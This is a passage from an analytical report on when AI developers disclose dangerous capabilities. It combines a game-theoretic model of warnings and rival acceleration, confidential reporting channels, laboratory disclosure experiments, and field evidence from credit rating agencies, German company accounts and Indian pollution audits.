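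1. A developer with evidence of danger publishes a warning or stays silent. The warning proves that the danger is real but does not mention the developer's progress.
2. Defenders act on the warning, for example by patching software, which makes an accident less likely.
3. The rival sees whether there is a warning, then keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. Speeding up makes an accident more likely.

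An accident would hurt both companies, so the developer has a reason to warn people even without a reward. Kartik and colleagues' theory leaves out that motive.

A warning gives the rival a reason to slow down, because confirmed danger makes rushing riskier. It also gives the rival a reason to speed up, because it suggests that the developer is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable.

In Ding's numerical example, one evaluation in five produces evidence of danger. Of the developers with such evidence, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of the rest. A rival that speeds up gains 10 if the developer is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, the rival also loses 3, or 6 if the developer has evidence of danger. After a warning, the rival therefore speeds up only if it thinks the developer is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. Without any news, speeding up would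 leave the rival 1.4 worse off on average, so it keeps to its plan.

If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. The cost of preparing a report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. The *return to reporting* is what the developer gains from the defenders' work plus any outside reward, and it starts at 4.

### Why the rival speeds up only some of the time

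Advanced developers withhold dangerous findings more often because they could lose their lead. The rival knows this, so it cannot assume that 70 percent of warnings come from advanced developers.

If the rival ignored every warning, both kinds of developer would report equally often. Advanced developers would then issue 70 percent of warnings, and the rival would do better by speeding up. But if the rival sped up after every warning, advanced developers would report 8 percent of their dangerous findings and the others 25 percent. Only 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced developers, too few to make speeding up worthwhile.

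In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Advanced developers report 18 percent of their dangerous findings, and less advanced developers report 28 percent. Exactly 60 percent of warnings then come from advanced developers, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not. If a report would cost 3 to prepare, a less advanced developer publishes it and an advanced one withholds it, even though the evidence is the same.

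Ding also analyzes a version in which the developer does not know how much speeding up would cost the rival. The rival then makes a definite choice rather than a random one, and the percentage describes the developer's uncertainty about that choice.

All this holds only if a dangerous finding is strong enough evidence that its developer is advanced. If fewer than 60 percent of the developers with such findings were advanced, the rival would never speed up. A finding that an AI model can hack banks is probably stronger evidence of progress than a finding that its safeguards are easy to get around, since any developer could have weak safeguards. The rival must also still be able to catch up. Ding notes that news of an insurmountable lead would discourage the rival, and advanced developers would then have a reason to report their findings.

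### When a bigger reward makes warnings harmful

A regulator might try to get more warnings by paying for them. The table shows what happens in Ding's illustration as the return to reporting rises. The developer gets a return of 0.75 from the defenders' work alone.

| Return to reporting | Dangerous findings reported by advanced developers | Dangerous findings reported by others | Rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
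|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

Each warning helps defenders lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but the rival adds 4 points if it speeds up. Warnings therefore reduce risk on average only if the rival speeds up less than 75 percent of the time. At a return of 4, warnings still reduce risk slightly. At a return of 7, the rival always speeds up, so each extra warning makes an accident more likely.

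These are small changes to a risk of 3.6 percent, and Ding chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them. The reversal also depends on the rival's haste adding more risk than the defenders remove. If a warning lowered the risk by 5 points instead of 3, it would be worth having even if the rival always reacted.

A regulator who checked only the published warnings could easily miss the change, because the harm would show up in the rival's research schedule. As the return rises from 0.75 to 6.6, the regulator would see more warnings, equally accurate and from the same mix of developers. The share from advanced developers stays at 60 percent because the rival speeds up just often enough to keep it there.

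Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower accident risk when there are no outside rewards for them. The developer bears the burden of reporting and any loss of its lead, and gains only a lower risk of an accident. It would therefore warn others only if the defenders' work reduced that risk more than a faster rival raised it. This reasoning fails if the warning protects the developer's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people.

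With no reward, however, there may be no warnings. If nobody expects a warning, the rival might take one as proof of a lead and speed up for certain. Even a less advanced developer would then lose 1, more than the 0.75 it would gain. Ding considers this outcome less plausible, because a less advanced developer has more to gain from giving a warning, and a rival that understood this would not speed up.

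The disclosure cost is fixed in Kartik and colleagues' theory, but here the cost of reporting depends on how advanced the developer is and on the return. At a return of 4, an advanced developer expects to lose 1.82 from the rival's response and a less advanced one 0.61. Raising the return by 1 would normally lower the net cost of reporting by 1, but here it also makes the rival speed up more often, which offsets 0.45 of that reduction for an advanced developer and 0.15 for a less advanced one.

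### What Mythos Preview revealed to competitors

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, was a warning of this kind. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the unreleased model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations so they could find and fix flaws. One of the partners was Google, which defends widely used software but also competes with Anthropic in AI.

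The same announcement included benchmark results and said that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any AI model on a variety of coding tasks, so competitors did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the danger. Ding's theory leaves out such direct evidence to isolate what a rival can work out from the warning alone.

A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's AI model with fewer restrictions on security work, and the extension of a program for vetted defenders. Willison (2026) wrote that the new model appeared to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos. But OpenAI had started the program in February, and its announcement doesn't mention Anthropic. Nothing public shows that the warning changed OpenAI's plans. Also, the acceleration Ding has in mind is a faster push for new capabilities, not better tools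 for defenders.

There is better evidence that developers react quickly to news of each other's progress. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that these rumors, together with a jump in the performance of an internal AI model, inspired the company to launch its own effort that day. Its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after they started. The rumor had led OpenAI to believe that an Anthropic employee and a university mathematician had solved Navier–Stokes, but they had solved a related problem. So a developer can speed up because it overestimates others' progress. But the rumor was not a safety warning, and OpenAI might have made the attempt without it.

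Warnings can also bring publicity. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports Altman's accusation. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a similar point about warnings of human extinction. If these critics are right, publicity works like an outside reward in Ding's theory. It would draw out more warnings, but the proof that voluntary warnings reduce risk would no longer apply.

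### Reporting in confidence

A developer could avoid much of the competitive harm by warning defenders without the rival finding out. Ding adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders, so a report through it lowers accident risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3. A confidential report has a return of 3.75, compared with 4 for a public one.

An advanced developer therefore loses 0.25 by reporting confidentially, but avoids the risk of losing 3 if the rival speeds up. It is indifferent between confidential and public reporting when the rival speeds up after about 8 percent of public warnings. If the rival sped up more often, every advanced developer would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to react to the remaining public warnings. If the rival sped up less often, all advanced developers would report publicly, and the rival would want to speed up every time.

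Adding the channel thus cuts the rival's response to a public warning from 61 to 8 percent. Advanced developers report 31 percent of their dangerous findings instead of 18, and they make about a third of these reports in confidence. Other developers report 33 percent instead of 28, all publicly. The table's figures for the two confidential-only arrangements come from Ding's formulas, and the outside reward is the same in every row.

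| Channels available | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Public only | 61% | −0.024 |
| Public, plus a confidential one that reaches fewer defenders | 8% | −0.159 |
| Confidential only, reaching fewer defenders | No public warnings | −0.125 |
| Confidential only, reaching all defenders | No public warnings | −0.200 |

The choice of channel matters even more if reporting is compulsory. If every developer in the illustration had to publish its dangerous findings, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced developers, the rival would always speed up, and accident risk would rise by 0.2 points. If developers instead had to report confidentially to all the defenders, accident risk would fall by 0.6 points.

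These figures assume that confidential reports never leak. When both channels are open, only advanced developers use the confidential one, so a rival that learned of a confidential report would know that the developer that filed it was ahead. If the rival had a 20 percent chance of finding out, advanced developers would have less reason to use the confidential channel, and the rival would speed up after 28 percent of public warnings instead of 8 percent. If reports leaked more than about half the time, nobody would use the confidential channel.

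O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed such a system for the United States in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, after interviewing 66 experts. A government office would receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers, auditors and independent researchers, and pass the important ones to people who could act on them. To address companies' fear of leaks, the proposal would keep an AI model's architecture, training data and training techniques out of the reports, and exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. Agreements could also bar the government from passing reports to competitors.

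Leaving out technical details protects a developer's methods, but the rival in Ding's theory would still react to the existence of the warning. O'Brien and colleagues also count other AI companies among the defenders, since they may need to check whether their own models pose the same danger. A company that received such a report would learn that somebody had reached the capability, and could probably guess who, since there are only a handful of leading developers. Passing on the description of the danger without naming the developer that found it, or waiting until that developer had released its model, would reduce this problem without removing it.

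No office of quite this kind exists, although California and New York now require developers to report some information confidentially. In the most prominent recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that each, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these directly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. A government statement three days earlier had referred only to "American SI companies", using the administration's abbreviation for Super Intelligence, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The two companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

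Withholding the dates makes it harder for competitors to judge how far ahead the two companies are. But competitors still know that unreleased AI models can find such weaknesses, and which companies have those models. The government could hardly have kept this warning confidential for long, because everyone who uses the affected cryptography has to replace it. A confidential report about a flaw in one company's software, however, can reach nearly everyone who needs it.

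Secrecy between developers also has a disadvantage. *Cooperating against catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, studies two companies that choose how fast to advance toward a safety threshold. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for the two to keep to a slower pace. A confidential channel might therefore prevent a rush after a particular warning but make a general agreement to slow down more likely to break down.

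### Would two reporting developers silence each other?

Ding's theory can't be used to answer this question, because only one developer has anything to report and only the other can speed up. In reality, both would have findings to report and could speed up. A fuller theory would have to specify how often both find the same danger, how much a second warning helps defenders, and what each developer learns about the other's progress from a warning or from silence. To predict what a regulator learns, it would also need to include a regulator that draws conclusions from silence, as Kartik and colleagues' model does.

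An extension of Ding's illustration suggests that adding an auditor could either reduce or increase the developer's disclosure. Suppose an auditor always has the same evidence as the developer and publishes it half the time. One warning is enough to alert both the defenders and the rival, and the rival reacts to warnings as often as before.

At a return of 4, most of what the developer gets for reporting is a reward of 3.25 for its own report. An advanced developer reports 18 percent of its dangerous findings without the auditor and 23 percent with it, because half the time the rival will find out anyway, and silence would then only forfeit the reward. Without a reward, the developer reports only to get the defenders to act. Half the time the auditor will get them to act anyway, so the developer's reporting falls by half, from 3.4 to 1.7 percent. These figures are calculated with the rival's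 response held fixed. A complete answer would recalculate that response, because the auditor also changes which developers the warnings come from.

A second developer could make the first either less or more willing to report. If the second had already warned about the same danger, another warning would do less to protect anyone, so the first would have less reason to give one. But the second developer would also know that it had reached the capability itself, so a warning from the first would be less likely to make it think it was behind. Reporting would then have less of a downside for the first developer. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

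## Do people in experiments behave as the model predicts?

The theory assumes that a developer can predict how an auditor's evidence would change the regulator's mind, and that the regulator can draw the right conclusion from silence. Experimenters have tested both abilities, mostly on students and people recruited online. Some have also added a second source to see how the first responds. But no known experiment has compared one source with two while also varying whether reporting or hiding is costly, so the theory's central prediction is untested.

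### Do people expect evidence to change other people's minds?

The prediction rests on a theorem about people who disagree. Each expects new evidence to move the other towards their own view, and expects better evidence to move the other further. Agranov and Detkova tested this in 2024 with about 600 Americans recruited online. They used factual statements on which people already had opinions, for example that rhino horn is made of keratin, the protein in hair and nails.

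About 200 of the participants took the test most relevant here. Each first said how likely a statement was to be true, then learned that a group of earlier participants had all given the same answer, such as 90 percent, and that each member of the group had afterwards received a hint. The hints were right either 65 or 90 percent of the time. The participant knew how accurate the hints were but did not see them, and had to predict the group's average belief after the group had received them. An accurate prediction could earn a $10 bonus.

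Participants who disagreed with the group expected the gap to shrink by an average of 12 percentage points with the weaker hints and 17 with the stronger ones. So people do expect evidence to bring others closer to their own view, but they greatly underestimate the added effect of stronger evidence. For a group that starts at 60 percent, the formula for D implies that the weaker hints should close 9 percent of the gap and the stronger ones 63 percent.

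Part of the 12 points may come from participants' habit of guessing near the middle of the scale. Participants who shared a group's average belief of 10 percent should have expected that average to stay the same. A straight line fitted to their predictions puts it at about 24 percent, or 16 percent if the line is fitted to the median. Most of the groups held strong opinions, so a guess nearer the middle would often have looked like a prediction that the group would move towards the participant's belief. The evidence for the direction the theorem predicts is therefore a little weaker than the averages suggest.

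Agranov and Detkova estimate that participants expected the stronger hints to close more of the gap in a disagreement only if the gap was wider than about 34 points. The quality of the hints made no difference on three politically charged statements, including one about American spending on foreign aid.

The main reason is that participants thought others would hardly distinguish a good hint from a poor one. Agranov and Detkova measured how much weight people give to a hint and to their initial opinion. An ideal reasoner would score 1 for both. When updating their own beliefs, participants gave 0.46 to the hint and 0.55 to the initial opinion, but they expected others to give 0.43 and 0.31. Both sets of weights pull beliefs towards the middle, whatever the quality of the hint.

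In the running example, a developer at its threshold and the regulator differ by only 0.10 to 0.15, a range in which participants ignored the second source's quality. In theory, an auditor that always has a finding and reports it moves the developer's threshold about four times as far as a second source that often has none. A developer that reasoned like these participants might respond to both in much the same way. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of a second source's effect, but casts doubt on the prediction that the effect grows with the source's quality. A company with a lot at stake could pay someone to work out its best response, so it might follow the model more closely than the participants did.

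Agranov and Detkova draw a similar conclusion about voluntary testing. In theory, someone who privately knows a product's quality is less willing to take a costly public test if the test is more revealing. If people underestimate how much a better test would change others' minds, a regulator could improve a voluntary test and deter fewer companies than the theory predicts.

### What happens when reporting is free?

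Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a single source that could report truthfully or say nothing, at no cost. Sources reported favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the receiver to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, describe both the withholding and the lack of suspicion as typical of experiments in which only one attribute matters to the receiver.

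In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) added a second source to that design. The experiment involved 173 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a source privately received a number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the source earned more for a higher guess. Complete unraveling would mean that every source with a number above 1 showed it.

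| Source's number | Reported, one source | Reported, two sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Even with one source, unraveling was far from complete, since three quarters of sources with a 2 stayed silent. A second source raised the overall reporting rate by 7 to 8 percentage points, mostly because sources with middle numbers reported more often.

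The two sources in Sheth's experiment held separate numbers but were competing to be chosen, so this result may not be evidence against the theory, which predicts no effect when reporting is free and the findings are independent. The receiver named a preferred source, which had a 75 percent chance of being selected for payment. The other had a 25 percent chance, and the source that wasn't selected earned nothing. When only one source reported its number, receivers preferred it more than nine times out of ten.

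Adding a second source therefore created a penalty for staying silent. The result is good evidence about two developers bidding for the same contract, but weaker evidence about an auditor that tests a developer's own model.

All of Sheth's sources had something to report, and the receivers knew it. In *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists* (Jansen and Pollak, 2015), two firms each learned about market demand only some of the time, and could share what they learned with their competitor. Participants often disclosed selectively, and this seemed to hold when the experimenters changed the information structure or the kind of competition. This setup is closer to the position of an AI regulator, who may not know which developers or auditors have findings to report. But a study of two firms doesn't show how either would have behaved alone.

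### How sceptical are receivers about silence?

Sheth's receivers were too trusting whether they faced one source or two. With one source, they guessed 2.29 on average after silence, but the true average was 1.85. Their own estimates of how often sources reported each number implied a guess of 1.99, so they did not fully act on their beliefs. With two sources, the average guess hardly changed, at 2.23, but the true average fell to 1.62 because sources hid fewer of the middle numbers. Receivers still earned more with two sources because they received more reports and had to guess less often.

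A regulator with the same weakness would make a lone developer disclose less. With one source, Sheth's receivers moved about 62 percent of the way from 3, the average of all the numbers, to the correct guess. If the regulator in the running example moved only 62 percent of the way from its prior to the correct silence belief, a lone developer's threshold would be 0.55 instead of 0.518 at a disclosure cost of 0.1. That is more than twice the change the theory predicts from adding a second source with the same interests.

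An auditor still has the predicted effect when the regulator makes this mistake, as long as the regulator reads the auditor's findings correctly. An auditor that always reports raises the trusting regulator's threshold for the developer from 0.55 to 0.60, almost the same rise as with a fully sceptical regulator. The developer still expects the auditor's evidence to correct the regulator's belief, whether or not that belief was reasonable.

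A regulator might not benefit from an additional source if having one made it less sceptical. In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) report an experiment in which competition led sellers to disclose more but also made buyers more naive, which cancelled the benefit to buyers. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to change buyers' behaviour. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when they feel safer.

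An early version of the experiment appears in Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams*. Each seller held several noisy pieces of evidence about a product's value and chose which to show, much like a developer that runs the same hacking test ten times and reports only the reassuring runs. Buyers bid less than the average of the evidence they saw, so they suspected that sellers were showing the more favorable evidence, but they still bid too much. In some versions, sellers could also buy more evidence, and buyers could not see whether they had. Sellers who bought more were more selective in what they showed, but buyers were also more cautious and overbid less on average.

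In AI, officials who know an auditor is involved may read a developer's silence too generously. In the running example with a concealment cost of 0.1, suppose an auditor has a finding half the time and always reports it. This should lower the developer's threshold from 0.318 to 0.299. That gain disappears if the auditor's presence makes the regulator move only about three quarters of the way from its prior to the correct silence belief. If the auditor always has a finding, the gain disappears only when the regulator moves about 40 percent of the way. So with a weak auditor, the regulator's complacency could easily outweigh the improvement in the developer's reporting, although the regulator would still have the auditor's own findings.

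Professional regulators may be more careful than students. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025) found in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* that buyers' scepticism adjusts properly in some contexts but not in others. But regulators rarely get the repeated feedback that helps people learn to distrust silence, since they may never find out what a silent developer was hiding.

### What happens when sources can lie at a cost?

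Only one of these experiments had both a second source and an explicit cost for what a source said, and that cost was for lying. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) ran 30 rounds online with 192 students from the University of Trento. In each group of three, two sources saw the same number between −100 and 100, and a decision maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One source always wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other always wanted "negative".

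A source could report any number, but paid more the further its report was from the truth. In half the groups only one source could report, and in the other half both did. The decision maker earned 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. A source earned 1,200 points if it got the guess it wanted and 400 if it didn't, minus the cost of any lie.

| | One source reports | Both sources report |
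|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Exactly truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Spending on lies per group and round | 86 points | 182 points |

The second source did not significantly increase the decision maker's earnings. It helped when both reports had the same sign, because one source was then reporting against its own interest. Decision makers were right 95 percent of the time in those cases, but only 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, when the reports had opposite signs.

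Total welfare fell because the second source spent about as much on lying as the first. The sources' prizes always added up to 1,600 points, so one source's gain was the other's loss. To make up for the extra 96 points spent on lies, the share of correct guesses would have had to rise by 24 percentage points. A correct decision might be worth much more to a safety regulator than it was in this experiment, but that would not help if the second source brought no clear improvement.

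Misreporting differs from withholding because the regulator has to doubt a source's reports as well as its silence. A disclosure cost discourages honesty, whereas a cost of lying discourages dishonesty, as a concealment cost does.

The experiment therefore bears more on concealment costs than on disclosure costs. In their 2019 version, Kartik and colleagues showed that, under some conditions, sources' choices are strategic complements when falsifying information is costly, as they are when concealing it is costly. A second source should then make the first more truthful. In the experiment, the source that wanted a "positive" guess falsely reported a positive number 39 percent of the time when it was alone and 46 percent when it had an opponent, while the average size of its lies hardly changed. These results show no sign of greater honesty, but they aren't a fair test of the theory because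 both sources knew the exact number. When opponents both know the same finding, even the theory for withholding gives no clear prediction about concealment costs.

Earlier experiments in which participants could lie freely also had mixed results. Albertazzi and colleagues report that some found decision makers learn more from two sources than from one, while others found no improvement. They also describe an experiment by Agranov and others in which sellers had private costs of lying about their products. Competition made sellers lie more often and buyers more credulous. Penczynski and colleagues found a similar pattern with sellers who could withhold information but not lie.

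### What would a direct test look like?

A direct test would keep Sheth's rule that sources can withhold but not lie, and give both sources independent evidence about the same question. It would compare one source with two when sources pay a fee for each report, when they pay nothing, and when they pay a fine for each finding withheld. The theory predicts that the second source will reduce the first one's reporting only under the fee and increase it only under the fine. Isolating this effect requires a fine that does not depend on whether the second source exposes the first.

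The predictions are hard to test in practice, mainly because the predicted effects are small. In the running example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, a second source with the same interests reduces the share of findings reported by about 1.3 percentage points. An experiment would need about 23,000 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size. Sheth's experiment had 3,120 decisions in total, many of them by the same people. With an auditor that always reports, the predicted fall is about 5.3 points, and 1,400 decisions in each group would be enough.

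Experimenters could look for a larger effect by using the earlier four-finding example, in which adding a rival can stop developers from reporting a finding of 0.7 altogether. But if moving the regulator from certain danger to certain safety were worth $10, a participant playing a lone developer would gain only about 33 cents by reporting that finding. Many participants might ignore such a small gain, so the stakes would have to be higher.

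## Has added reporting crowded out disclosure in practice?

No known study isolates how adding an evaluator affects what an AI developer discloses. The closest field evidence comes from credit rating agencies, German companies and Indian pollution auditors. In the first two cases, when some sources reported more, others reported less or less accurately, though probably not for the reason Kartik and colleagues give. In India, auditors reported far more truthfully after a regulator changed who chose and paid them and had some of their measurements repeated.

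### When other companies must publish their accounts

German law requires companies to publish financial statements if their owners have limited liability, but not if their owners are personally liable for the debts. Until 2007 the authorities hardly enforced the rule, and only 5 to 10 percent of the companies it covered complied. Germany then introduced central enforcement, an online register and escalating fines, and compliance rose above 90 percent.

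Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2021), in *When you talk, I remain silent*, examined what happened to the companies without this duty. They used the records of Creditreform, Germany's largest corporate credit bureau, which covered several million companies between 2000 and 2011. After the reform, the share of limited-liability companies whose statements the bureau held rose by 68 percent, while the share for the other companies fell by 43 percent. The two shares had been similar before the reform, and the second began to fall only when the newly enforced statements became public.

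The bureau may simply have asked for fewer statements. It estimates a company's missing figures from those of others in the same industry, so it had less need to collect the rest once the new accounts were published. Similarly, a regulator with a detailed report from an auditor could ask the developer fewer questions, and the developer would then report less without having decided to hide more.

Breuer and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, in which they measured directly what companies published. Medium-sized limited-liability companies must publish detailed, audited accounts, but small ones only need to publish a condensed, unaudited balance sheet with brief notes. In the years studied, 2008 to 2011, a company counted as small if it stayed below two of three thresholds: 50 employees, €9.68 million in sales and €4.84 million in assets. Companies just above and just below the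 dividing line are much alike, apart from their legal requirements.

The researchers divided the length of each company's filing by the number of clicks the filing received on the official website. They used the same ratio for much larger companies to estimate how much a company would publish if it were free to choose. Near the line, medium-sized companies published about 65 percent more than this benchmark and small ones 35 percent less. So for every 10 percent more that medium-sized companies published, small ones published about 5 percent less.

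The benchmark is questionable because it assumes that companies of every size would voluntarily publish the same amount per reader. But the gap between small and medium-sized companies doesn't depend on the benchmark. That gap was wider in industries where companies' values tend to move together, and where more medium-sized companies operated in the same local industry. Both patterns make sense if banks and other readers learn about one company from the accounts of its neighbours.

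A small company that publishes more than it has to gives information to its competitors, and it faces no penalty for keeping quiet. The disclosure cost therefore outweighed any concealment cost, and the companies responded in the direction Kartik and colleagues predict. But Breuer and colleagues attribute the response to free-riding. When a bank can judge a small manufacturer partly from its neighbours' accounts, the manufacturer gains less from publishing its own.

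The drop in disclosure also seems too large for Kartik and colleagues' mechanism alone to explain. In the running example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, a lone developer reports 48 percent of its findings. For that share to fall by 35 percent, other sources would have to remove about 60 percent of the regulator's uncertainty. A bank can hardly learn that much about a particular firm from other companies' accounts. The comparison is rough, because the length of a filing is not the same as the share of findings reported, but free-riding or a flaw in the benchmark probably explains much of the drop.

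Breuer and colleagues cite other evidence that also fits substitution. In 2016 Baginski and Hinson found that companies started to issue earnings forecasts when their peers stopped. Some theories predict the opposite, and Breuer and colleagues list a 2018 paper by Lin and others among the work on them. If published accounts draw investors' attention to the companies that publish, the rest may publish more to win it back. Sheth's laboratory participants, who competed to be chosen, did disclose more when they had a competitor. Small German companies may have had less reason to compete for attention, because few of them seek money from the public.

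The German case is more like a law that covers only some developers than like the arrival of an auditor. California's SB 53, for example, applies only to the most advanced developers. A smaller developer with a similar model could publish less about its own because it decides that regulators and customers already know enough about such models.

### A third credit rating agency

A credit rating is an agency's assessment of how likely a company is to repay its bonds. The company pays for the rating, which investors can use for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated this business until a third, Fitch, began to grow in the late 1990s. Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

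Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch had gained more of the ratings market with industries where it had gained less. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became a worse guide to the interest rates that investors demanded. Politicians and regulators had hoped that more competition would improve ratings.

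The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These figures come from one of several versions of the analysis.

Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where default was already hard to predict. They predicted default from companies' accounts instead of their ratings, and this worked just as well in industries where Fitch was strong. They also found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. These results make it more likely that competition lowered rating quality, though Fitch did not enter industries at random.

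The older agencies kept issuing ratings, and they rated more than 99.95 percent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. A rating is a judgment, so an agency can make it more favourable without withholding or inventing any evidence. Kartik and colleagues' theory leaves out this possibility.

Becker and Milbourn offer two possible explanations, both involving competition for clients. One is that an agency gives accurate ratings to protect its reputation, which brings in future business. A third agency takes some of that business, so the first has less to lose from an inaccurate rating. Similarly, in the model by Carlin, Davies and Iannaccone, firms lose less by concealing information when they have more competitors. The other is that companies shop around for the most favourable rating.

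A private AI auditor is in a similar position if a developer can replace it. The danger is greatest for overall judgments such as "the risk is low", which are more like ratings than test scores are. If several auditing firms competed for a few large developers' business, each might make its judgments slightly more generous. The regulator would then receive more reports but could learn less from each.

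Two evaluators can share a client instead of competing for it. France requires companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint two audit firms, which divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single report. The company doesn't have to choose between the two firms, but each firm may be tempted to rely on the other's work. It is hard to tell from these joint reports what either firm would have disclosed alone.

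### When the regulator chooses the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. Normally the factory chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator. It included 473 factories. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual system, and the others got a new one with four changes:

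- Factories had to use an auditor assigned to them at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. According to Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 percent. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements, since factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

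Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the usual system falsely showed that a factory complied. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Factories also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

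The experiment made hiding a violation riskier for the auditor than reporting it. Under the usual system, the opposite was true. An auditor who reported a violation could lose the client, while dishonest auditors could lose their licence under the rules but faced little oversight in practice. Under the new system, the factory couldn't dismiss the auditor, and a repeated measurement could expose a false reading.

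The agency that repeated the measurements was a second source, so the experiment comes close to testing the effect of adding an evaluator when hiding findings is costly. The auditors reported more bad news, as the theory predicts. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed, although other evidence in their data suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The auditors could also make up readings, which the theory rules out.

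A regulator could copy this for AI by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a common fund and having someone else repeat a sample of their tests. Current practice is closer to Gujarat's old system, since developers hire their own auditors under both the Illinois law and the White House accord. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and warns there that payment by the developer limits the independence of outside testers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

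The repeated measurements would be easier to copy for some tests than for others. A second evaluator with access to the same version of a model can rerun a hacking challenge many times and compare the success rates, but can't so easily check an auditor's opinion about why a model misbehaved.

An outside test may expose a problem without making the company admit it. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University tested two Volkswagen diesels on the road and found that they emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat, after US regulators had threatened not to approve its next diesel models. The added tester mattered a great deal, but Volkswagen disclosed what it knew only when it faced a much larger penalty than bad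 publicity.

The German fines confirm that a concealment cost can greatly increase reporting, but we can't tell from them whether a company facing such a fine reports even more when others report too. One result from Breuer and colleagues comes close to answering this. After the reform, the credit bureau was less likely to hold a company's statements if more of the companies in its local industry had limited liability. However, that estimate combines companies that faced fines with companies that did not, and the bureau's choices about what to collect may explain it.

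### Are AI developers disclosing less?

Outside testing of AI models has grown since 2023. If this testing crowded out developers' own reporting, developers should have become less transparent as it grew. The best-known measure of their transparency, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, seems at first to show such a decline. The index is run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, and it gives a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information the developer makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of all three editions.

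| Edition | Average score | Companies | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | Companies' reports for seven, public sources for six |

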